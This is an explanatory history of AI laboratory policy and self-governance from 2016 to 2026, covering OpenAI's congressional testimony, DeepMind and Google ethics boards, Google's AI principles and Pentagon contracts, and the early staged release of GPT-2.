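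The project began with "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants split into groups to imagine attacks and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

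Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least in the laboratory, or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to change threats in three ways:

- Existing attacks would become cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets.
- Attacks that no human could manage, such as steering thousands of tiny drones at once, would become possible.
- Attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

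Fraudulent emails illustrate the first and third changes. A criminal can send a crude message to a million people, or study one victim and write that person a convincing one. Studying victims takes labour, so the criminal has to choose between scale and quality. A program that does the research and the writing removes the need to choose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied similar reasoning to physical attacks and to politics, including surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Face-swapped pornographic videos, known as deepfakes, began to spread online while the paper was being written.

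They made four general recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that others can turn their work to harm, let this influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow good practice from older disciplines with the same problem, such as computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.
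4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, security experts and the general public.

The first two recommendations respond to a vicious circle that workshop participants had described. Officials who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers who fear bad rules avoid the subject, which leaves officials no better informed. A laboratory policy team is one way to break the circle, so some of the authors were recommending the kind of arrangement they already worked in. The authors also asked policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits of doing so justified it.

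The report was modest as a forecasting exercise. It gave no probabilities, and its authors called it exploratory. Its main contribution was a list of questions about how openly researchers should publish. AI researchers normally put their methods, and often their code, online for anyone to use. The authors suggested studying three alternatives: assessing the risks of some results before publication, sharing them only with trusted organisations, and "central access", in which people use a system through its owner's computers without receiving the software.

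Central access makes it easier to stop abuse, because the owner can limit or cut off a user. It is also a way to make money, and in June 2020 OpenAI began to sell access to its language models this way. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial. It also recorded that some participants thought the concentration of power in a few AI providers was the biggest threat, but it did not pursue this because its authors had chosen to deal only with direct attacks. That decision kept the project manageable, but it left out the risk that applied most directly to large laboratories.

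### What OpenAI asked Congress for

OpenAI's staff testified to Congress three times between late 2016 and mid-2018. Brockman testified first, to the Senate. In April 2018 Clark (2018) testified to a House subcommittee on information technology, and his written testimony included the text of OpenAI's new charter. Brockman testified again on 26 June 2018, at a House Science Committee hearing entitled "Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility".

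| Testimony | Requests about measurement | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, November 2016 | Contests for systems that act in the real world; government monitoring and forecasting of the whole field | More money for basic research; more AI academics, with better pay on federal grants; grants that bring in other disciplines; regular meetings between industry and the White House's AI subcommittee |
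| Clark, April 2018 | More contests; long-term funding for measurement; a lead agency, perhaps NIST; perhaps a revived Office of Technology Assessment | Discussion between officials and researchers about ethical norms; more funded doctorates, including for foreign students; help for university start-ups; retraining for workers |
| Brockman, June 2018 | More resources for finding out how fast AI is advancing and what might slow it | Groundwork for international coordination, starting with measurement |

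The other requests changed from one hearing to the next, but each time OpenAI asked the government to measure AI. In 2016 the stated purpose was to separate real progress from hype. Brockman used DARPA's contests for driverless cars as his example. In 2004 the best car managed seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and in 2007 six of eleven teams finished a course that imitated city streets. A contest like this gives researchers a target and officials evidence they can understand. Brockman was also supporting a White House recommendation, made a month earlier, that the government track AI milestones. He also offered that, if officials told laboratories what they needed to know, the laboratories could monitor it in their own work and report back.

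Clark's work on the AI Index had shown him how much information was missing. Companies kept the performance of their driverless cars secret, robotics researchers had no standard tests, and nobody knew much about where governments and businesses were using AI. He proposed that one agency take the lead in measuring AI, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that already worked on AI standards, "may be a logical agency". He also asked whether Congress should revive its own research body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. The two proposals would have given both the executive and the legislature their own experts. Clark told the subcommittee that however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the surest way to a correct view was "learning about it yourself".

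Two months later Brockman gave an example of what such measurement could show. OpenAI had calculated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months, growing 300,000-fold in six years. At the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, he said, it would have grown only 12-fold. He used this to argue that AGI might arrive sooner than most people expected. The calculation was valuable, but it also shows why Clark wanted a public body to make such measurements. OpenAI was giving legislators evidence for its own view of the future, and they had no agency that could check it.

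Brockman's plan for governments to start cooperating on measurement is a sensible first step because nobody has to give anything up, and specialists who had worked out common standards would already know one another if more difficult negotiations became necessary. Cooperation gets harder as the measurements become more useful, since a government that learns how advanced its own laboratories are may not want its rivals to know.

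In June 2019 Clark returned to Congress and asked for the equivalent of a "publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI (Clark, 2019). He wanted the government to test commercial AI products for harmful failures such as bias, perhaps with tests developed by NIST, and he supported a bill that would have increased the agency's funding. He also said federal departments should be more open about the AI they buy. The same month, he testified to the House Intelligence Committee about faked video, audio and text.

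None of the requests would have required a laboratory to disclose anything. Clark had identified company secrecy as a cause of the problem, but he proposed contests, public funding and tests of products on sale. Companies could stay out of the contests, and the tests would not cover unreleased systems. Bill Hibbard had already proposed compulsory disclosure to the White House in 2016.

OpenAI's witnesses were also cautious about law. At the April 2018 hearing, Clark said that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient", FedScoop reported. He proposed a set of shared ethical norms among developers, which he thought could become templates for later law. One benefit, he wrote, was that the country would not "end up needing to do reactive regulation". Many people with no stake in a laboratory held similar views in 2018, so this advice does not prove bias, though it would have suited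 a laboratory.

OpenAI still asks for public measurement. In its current policy agenda, it wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, as the main federal institution for the most advanced AI.

### DeepMind, Google and Microsoft

Much less is known about comparable staff at the larger companies. DeepMind sent three people to the Oxford workshop, and Google and Microsoft's research division sent one each, but none of them co-wrote the published report. Two of the DeepMind participants, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, were AI safety researchers. Google's participant, Tim Hwang, worked on its public policy for AI. DeepMind and Google had also written to the White House in 2016, so both companies had people thinking about policy. It is hard to establish how many there were, what they told officials in private, or whether their managers took their advice.

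Temperament explains part of the difference. Clark and Brundage liked to write and talk about their work, and a non-profit looking for attention had reason to let them. Google and Microsoft already had government affairs departments that handled AI as one subject among many, and companies with products to defend tend to be careful about what employees say. Clark told Congress in 2019 that industry was cautious with governments because it feared that officials would misunderstand and make bad policy.

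OpenAI is the best-documented case but may be a poor guide to other laboratories. Most of the documentation comes from its policy team, and nobody outside the team has published a careful study of whether the officials Clark briefed understood AI better afterwards.

### Expertise and conflict of interest

Clark argued in 2019 that government lacked people whose job was to follow the technology and discuss it with researchers. Universities did not fill the gap, since they rarely rewarded younger academics for work on policy. They were also struggling to meet demand from students. Berkeley admitted 13 of 474 applicants for doctoral places in AI in 2011, and 46 of 2,229 in 2018. Companies were hiring researchers away from universities. Laboratory employees were among the few people who both understood the newest systems and had paid time to explain them.

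An internal team can also change what its own laboratory does. Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in a model, and with driving the first several "system cards", which describe a model's risks and the tests it has undergone. An outside think tank could have recommended both practices but could not have carried them out. The practices are public, but this assessment of his teams' role is his own.

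The conflict of interest can affect which subjects a policy team chooses, when it publishes a paper and which proposals it leaves out, even if no one lies. Clark acknowledged this in a footnote to his 2019 testimony, writing that he could speak bluntly partly because OpenAI sold no products and so had no business that regulators could damage. By the same reasoning, its staff would have more reason to be cautious once it started selling them. OpenAI had already set up a for-profit arm that March, and it began selling access to its models a year after the hearing.

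Even as a pure non-profit, OpenAI wanted its staff to have influence, and it belonged to a field that would gain from the research money it asked Congress to spend. But its central request counts in its favour, because lobbyists benefit when officials depend on them, and Clark was asking Congress to build the expertise that would make him less necessary. The best defence of laboratory policy teams in general is likewise that they are a stopgap until the state has its own staff, though this defence weakens each year the state does not hire them.

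### What became of the team

Clark left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded a rival laboratory, Anthropic, with Amodei and others. He was its head of policy for several years. In 2026 Anthropic announced that he would become head of public benefit and lead a new Anthropic Institute, whose engineers, economists and social scientists are to tell the public what the company learns about the effects of advanced AI. Brockman gave OpenAI's policy arm a similar job in 2018, when OpenAI had far less money at stake than Anthropic did in 2026.

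Brundage stayed at OpenAI for more than six years. His last post was senior adviser for "AGI readiness", in which he advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. When he resigned in October 2024 he wrote that neither was ready, and nor was any other leading laboratory. He gave three reasons for leaving:

- **Publication.** People now examined everything OpenAI published from so many angles that he could not write about all the subjects he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable in industry, and had helped to write the company's rules, but "the constraints have become too much".
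- **Independence.** He was sure that working there had biased him to some extent, and he thought people were "right to question policy ideas coming from industry".
- **Work done.** He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and believed he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world.

OpenAI broke up Brundage's team. Its economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others joined various teams. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) described how the company had gradually narrowed Brundage's job while hiring people with political experience. Anna Makanju, a former national security official under Obama, ran its early contacts with governments. Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative who had worked for Airbnb, became head of global affairs. Meyer suggested that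 losing the economists may have finally led Brundage to leave. Brundage did not give this as a reason, and Meyer could not reach him for comment.

Today "policy team" often means something else at OpenAI. Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Lehane "leads our policy team". Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) calls him the company's top lobbyist and reports three new hires for work on state policy, two of whom most recently worked on public policy for Amazon and Meta. OpenAI's page *Our approach to public policy* lists "direct lobbying and advocacy" among the company's activities and explains it as "providing policymakers with insight into AI and its societal impacts". In 2018 Brockman described the policy arm's task in nearly the same terms but did not use the word "lobbying".

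Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has supported Leading the Future, a political spending group concerned with AI. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI calls this a personal matter and says it has given nothing to such groups or to candidates.

OpenAI still does policy research. In June 2026 it announced that Dean Ball, one of the chief drafters of President Trump's AI Action Plan, would head a team called Strategic Futures. The team will study the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between laboratories, governments and society, much as the earlier team did. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) notes that Ball often criticises both AI companies and government, but also that it is difficult for a company to employ someone who helped write the government's plan. In 2016 and 2018 OpenAI had hired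 people who had studied or reported on the field, whereas Ball had just made policy in the White House.

When Brundage left, OpenAI offered him money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and it would have had no right to review his work before publication. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to. He went on to co-found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that launched in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from evaluating themselves. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against common standards. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed on a podcast the institute's case for auditing the organisations that build AI models as well as the models.

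## Company ethics boards, councils and the Partnership on AI

The policy staff of AI laboratories dealt mainly with what governments might do. Between 2014 and 2019, their employers also set up boards and councils and made written commitments to govern their own conduct. This self-governance consists of rules and oversight that a company adopts without being legally required to. It is one part of corporate governance, which *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) takes to include regulation and finance as well as management.

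Self-governance took four forms in these years. An internal board reviews a company's projects, usually in private. An outside advisory council comments at the company's invitation. A published set of commitments lets the public compare what the company does with what it promised. A shared body belongs to several companies and may also admit campaign groups and academics.

These bodies can be compared by who chooses their members, whether they can stop a project, and whether they must publish anything. If managers choose the members, managers can also drop them. A body that cannot stop a project provides advice, not oversight. If it does not have to publish anything, outsiders cannot tell whether it does any work.

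| Case | Who chose the members or wrote the text | What it could stop | What it had to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (internal, 2014) | Undisclosed | Reportedly, Google taking sole control of DeepMind's AGI technology | Nothing |
| Partnership on AI (shared, 2016) | The founding companies at first | Nothing that a member company did | Nothing about members' conduct |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society (internal research unit, 2017) | DeepMind | Nothing | Nothing, though it could publish research |
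| OpenAI's Charter (commitments, 2018) | OpenAI | OpenAI's own pursuit of AGI, in one situation | No record of compliance |
| Google's AI Principles (commitments, 2018) | Google | Weapons and three other kinds of application | No record of decisions |
| Google's advisory council (outside, 2019) | Google | Nothing | A report that Google planned |

### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, neither company confirmed that the deal included an ethics board. The public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Within days Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. They wondered whether the purchase was connected to the seven robotics companies Google had bought the previous December, one of which held contracts with the US military.

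Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that senior people at DeepMind now cited the board as a sign that the company was leading on ethics. They still would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The newspaper had asked repeatedly and received one answer on the record.

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the sale, senior London barristers drafted it, and Google and DeepMind signed it in the year before the purchase. It gave the ethics board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might build, so that Google could not take it over alone. Another source said that all three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had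 been a priority from its earliest days.

If this account is right, DeepMind had the strongest governance instrument of any AI company in the period, because a court can enforce a contract. But the account rests on anonymous sources, and the arrangement protected the founders' control more clearly than it protected the public. The board could keep Google from controlling AGI, but no independent person is known to have had a say in how the founders would use it. The agreement also covered a technology that did not exist, and DeepMind had little protection over ordinary products. DeepMind relied on Google for money, having lost £282 million in 2017.

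In February 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a hospital patient was getting worse. Because Streams needed patient records, Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. He also wrote that the data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would move into Google's own health business, after giving its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products.

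One member of the panel, Mike Bracken, had left in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for members to have the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. That was an advantage over the secret ethics board, but the panel still had no vote on the move to Google. The British information commissioner, whose finding had legal weight, concluded that one of the hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data.

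Neither company has published the review agreement. DeepMind remained a separate entity inside Google until 2023, when it merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, as the AI Now Institute notes. A board of founders also loses its purpose when the founders leave. Suleyman had left by the time of the merger, and in August 2026 *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described Hassabis as the outgoing chief executive.

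### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation to discuss AI's effects and publish good practice. Apple joined a few months later. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had commissioned the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future, was one of the Partnership's first two chairs. VentureBeat (2020) reported that by October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups such as Human Rights Watch.

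Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019. It said then that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments had to add binding safeguards. It hoped the Partnership would let campaigners influence companies. Access Now resigned in October 2020, making two complaints in its letter.

The first was that Access Now saw a shrinking role for civil society and had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaigners systematically. This is serious evidence because influencing companies was the reason for joining, but it comes from one member after about a year.

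The second complaint was that members disagreed too much to produce anything Access Now could use. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and VentureBeat reported its conclusion that the Partnership was unlikely to support one. This is weaker evidence than the first complaint about whether the Partnership worked, because any body that includes both the sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it will struggle to agree on a ban. A forum can also be useful without agreement, and Access Now said it had learned from its peers there. But campaigners cannot outvote a company about its own products, even though they make up more than half of the members.

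In 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, all founders of the Partnership, stopped providing facial recognition to police forces. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* attributes this to a combination of non-profit groups, the public, governments and the companies' own managers. Most of the pressure came from people who could campaign in public without first reaching agreement with the companies.

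### DeepMind's ethics unit and OpenAI's Charter

In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, with a small staff and unpaid outside fellows, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied subjects such as privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. The unit resembled a policy team more than an ethics board, because its staff could publish research but had no authority over what DeepMind built.

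OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, to stay at the front of the field, and to cooperate with other institutions. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* infers that managers played the central part in drafting and approving the Charter.

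OpenAI's Charter promised that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI wanted to prevent the last stage of development from becoming a race in which nobody had time for precautions.

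No other company in these years promised to give up so much. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough, careful enough and well-intentioned enough, so a management that did not want to stop would only have to decide that the rival failed one of these tests. The Charter names no outside judge and sets no penalty for a wrong decision.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

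Project Maven was a US Defense Department project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's involvement. Some resigned the next month. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens of resignations, while TechSpot later counted at least 13 resignations and more than 4,600 signatures.

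About a week before it published any principles, Google said it would not renew the contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The principles followed on 7 June, too late to have caused the withdrawal, and are better understood as Google's attempt to settle how it would handle similar cases in future.

Google set out seven objectives, among them social benefit, safety, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias, and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business. It then listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

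1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

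Google added that it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google would not pursue certain government contracts but would still do everything it could within the guidelines to support the military.

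The first item contained its own exception, and the third depended on norms that governments dispute. The weapons item was the firmest, but it might not have excluded Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video does not injure anyone. It is debatable whether the software "directly" facilitates injury when an analyst uses the labels to choose a target, and Google would have decided that question itself.

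The pledge still had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a very large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, saying in part that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. General-purpose services were harder to judge. In 2021, with the pledge in force, Google took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. Google has maintained that the contract is not aimed at weapons or intelligence work.

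### The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise on the hardest questions under its principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), by Google's head of global affairs, named eight members, including the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

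The dispute was over Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter asking Google to remove her for views they called "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Acquisti withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that outside campaigners also criticised the panel. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it, saying that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

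Google had good reason to want a range of political views on the council, since its products affect people across the political spectrum. But it had chosen every member itself, so employees and campaigners saw each appointment as an endorsement by the company. If universities or civil rights groups had nominated some of the members, Google could have defended the process without defending each person. The council also offered its members too little to justify the controversy they faced, since they would have given advice four times with no assurance that Google would follow any of it.

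### The weapons pledge since 2025

In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In *Responsible AI*, the company explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks. It pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that they promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

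In 2018 Google weighed benefits against risks for general harm and ruled out weapons separately. Since 2025 it has weighed benefits against risks for all uses, including weapons. Hassabis described the same test in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that the benefits had to substantially outweigh the risks and that "our values and our intent has not changed". Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, later wrote in an essay for Transformer that Hassabis had also denied any change in the principles, though Hassabis had announced the changes himself.

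Hassabis may have been sincere about his intentions, but a published commitment is useful to outsiders because they don't have to know a company's intentions. They lost that assurance when the list was removed.

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. In a letter quoted in The Washington Post's *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, they argued that Google could not know how the armed forces used its models on secret networks, and so could not prevent harmful uses. Google signed a classified agreement the same day, which a spokesperson described as an extension of one from the previous November.

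Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* relayed the terms that The Information had reported:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Both sides accept that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home, unless people have appropriate oversight and control.
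- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

The third term looks like the old pledge, but lawyers doubted that it binds anyone. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon, ignoring protest*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said the wording means only that the uses it describes are unwelcome, so they would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between the choice of a target and the order to fire. In 2016 DeepMind had asked the White House to support a treaty against weapons that attack without meaningful human control.

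Google says that giving the government access to its commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security, and that it still opposes autonomous weapons without human oversight and domestic mass surveillance. PC Gamer noted that Google's February 2026 progress report calls the AI Principles its "north star standards". The three general headings of 2025 do not conflict with the Pentagon contract, but the 2018 list would at least have required Google to explain why classified military use did not fall under it.

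### Was self-governance a good idea?

Supporters of self-governance argued that companies could act faster than legislatures and understood the technology better, and that in most areas there was no law to rely on.

Companies could adopt rules quickly and drop them just as quickly. Google published its principles about two months after the Maven petition, while the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. Google later dropped its weapons ban without needing anyone else's consent, whereas a legislature would have to vote to repeal one.

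The claim about expertise was true of companies' employees, and Greene said that Google's leading AI researchers had helped to guide the principles. It was a weaker argument for the boards. DeepMind's founders understood their technology but were judging their own project. The members of Google's council were independent and learned, but they would have seen only what Google chose to show them. Good oversight needs both knowledge and independence, and none of these bodies is known to have had both.

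The absence of law was the best of the three points in 2014, though the information commissioner's finding shows that some law already applied. A lack of law gives a company good reason to write its own rules in the meantime, but it doesn't justify a legislature's delay. The gap may last for military uses, which the EU's AI Act exempts, so the terms on which a company sells its models are among the few limits on those uses.

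The argument also assumes that a company will keep its rules when they become expensive. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it insisted on a contractual guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped working with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court. Soon afterwards OpenAI signed a classified agreement, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said would prevent the same uses. One company can hold to a limit, but the customer can go elsewhere if a competitor accepts looser terms. Only a rule that applies to all companies, which in practice means a law, prevents this.

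### Staff pressure

Employees achieved more than the boards in these cases, at least up to 2019. The Maven petition helped to end a contract, which none of the boards or councils is known to have done. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* also credits the press, since Google's managers withdrew from Maven after both media coverage and worker protests.

The 2018 protest at Google worked partly because employees knew about a specific project and its contract was coming up for renewal, so managers could give way by letting it expire. Google also needed its AI researchers. Hodson made a similar point about DeepMind, whose staff were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might otherwise have gone to Facebook or Apple.

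By 2026 these conditions had weakened. The work was secret, and OpenAI and xAI, which might have hired dissatisfied researchers, had signed classified agreements too. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the main organised opposition was an open letter with about a thousand signatures, and a DeepMind researcher told the magazine that many colleagues had not heard of the deal. Turner had proposed contract limits that experts in military and surveillance law praised. He recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis passed the proposals to senior policy staff, who did not respond before Google signed.

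Staff pressure is also a poor substitute for public oversight, even when it succeeds. Employees are not elected, they can act only on what they know, and they may object to a council's members as readily as to a weapons contract. The people whose pressure ended Google's 2019 council had not proposed a stronger replacement, and Google did not announce one.

Some of the objectors have since left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, took sick leave and holiday from the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, then resigned in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other employees had left or were preparing to leave. Resignations draw attention to a contract, but they also leave fewer employees who would sign the next petition.

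## Staged release and the GPT-2 decision of 2019

Google's principles and advisory council dealt with which uses of AI the company would support. Laboratories had to decide far more often what to publish. Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover", though he meant basic research, not product details. DeepMind, for example, had published the techniques its programs used to learn Atari video games, but not its work on applying them to Google's data centres. Publishing helped laboratories attract good scientists and build on one another's results.

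AI researchers often publish their code and trained models, whereas most scientists publish a description of what they found. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews to explain why this matters to governments. Researchers upload a model so that colleagues can check that it works as described. They think of the upload as a kind of lab notebook, but anyone can download the model and use it. Shevlane writes that AI systems therefore travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because they are treated as scientific knowledge and not as possibly dangerous machines. Governments usually regulate the sale or use of a technology, and by then copies of a model may be everywhere, so the few researchers who decided whether to publish it had more control over who got it than any official did.

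### What staged release means

In a staged release, a developer publishes a family of models in steps, from weaker to stronger, and watches what people do with each before publishing the next. OpenAI began to use the term in May 2019 and said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each step.

In a staged release, the developer announces the strongest model at the start, explains why it is withholding that model, and expects to publish it unless something goes wrong. A laboratory that keeps a model secret tells outsiders nothing about it or never intends to release it.

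The practice is closer to that of security researchers, who usually report a software flaw privately to its maker, wait for a repair and then publish the details. OpenAI borrowed their vocabulary when it called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A day later the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, compared the case to "zero-day" flaws, for which no repair exists yet. The comparison is imperfect because a software maker can fix a flaw, but there is no such repair for readers who believe a fake news story. A delay helps them only if someone uses the time to build detectors, change the rules of online platforms or warn the public.

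### From February to November 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that it produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

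OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. The company published a paper and the smallest of four versions, and withheld the other three, the training data and the training code. The remaining versions followed over nine months, according to the final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Synced (2019) reported the last release on 5 November. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training.

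| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

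In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it revised its position in May and adopted the idea of a staged release. Solaiman and colleagues simplify this history when they describe the nine months as a single staged process.

In May OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions privately, eventually with four university partners. Cornell studied whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied the model's use by extremists, Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Under the agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

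To justify holding the model back, OpenAI argued that people could misuse it at scale, that a delay would give defenders time, and that deciding in the open would set an example for other laboratories.

### Misuse at scale

In the 80,000 Hours interview on the day of the announcement, Brundage said he was impressed by the coherence of the text together with the superhuman speed at which the model wrote it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and fraudulent emails. The report on malicious use had described the same danger a year earlier, before there was a working program.

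Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain tested how convincing GPT-2's text was. In their early work, a person chose the better texts, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the chosen articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

Kreps and McCain then automated the process. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.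 Many readers could not follow their story's logic, and one noticed that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the author might not be human.

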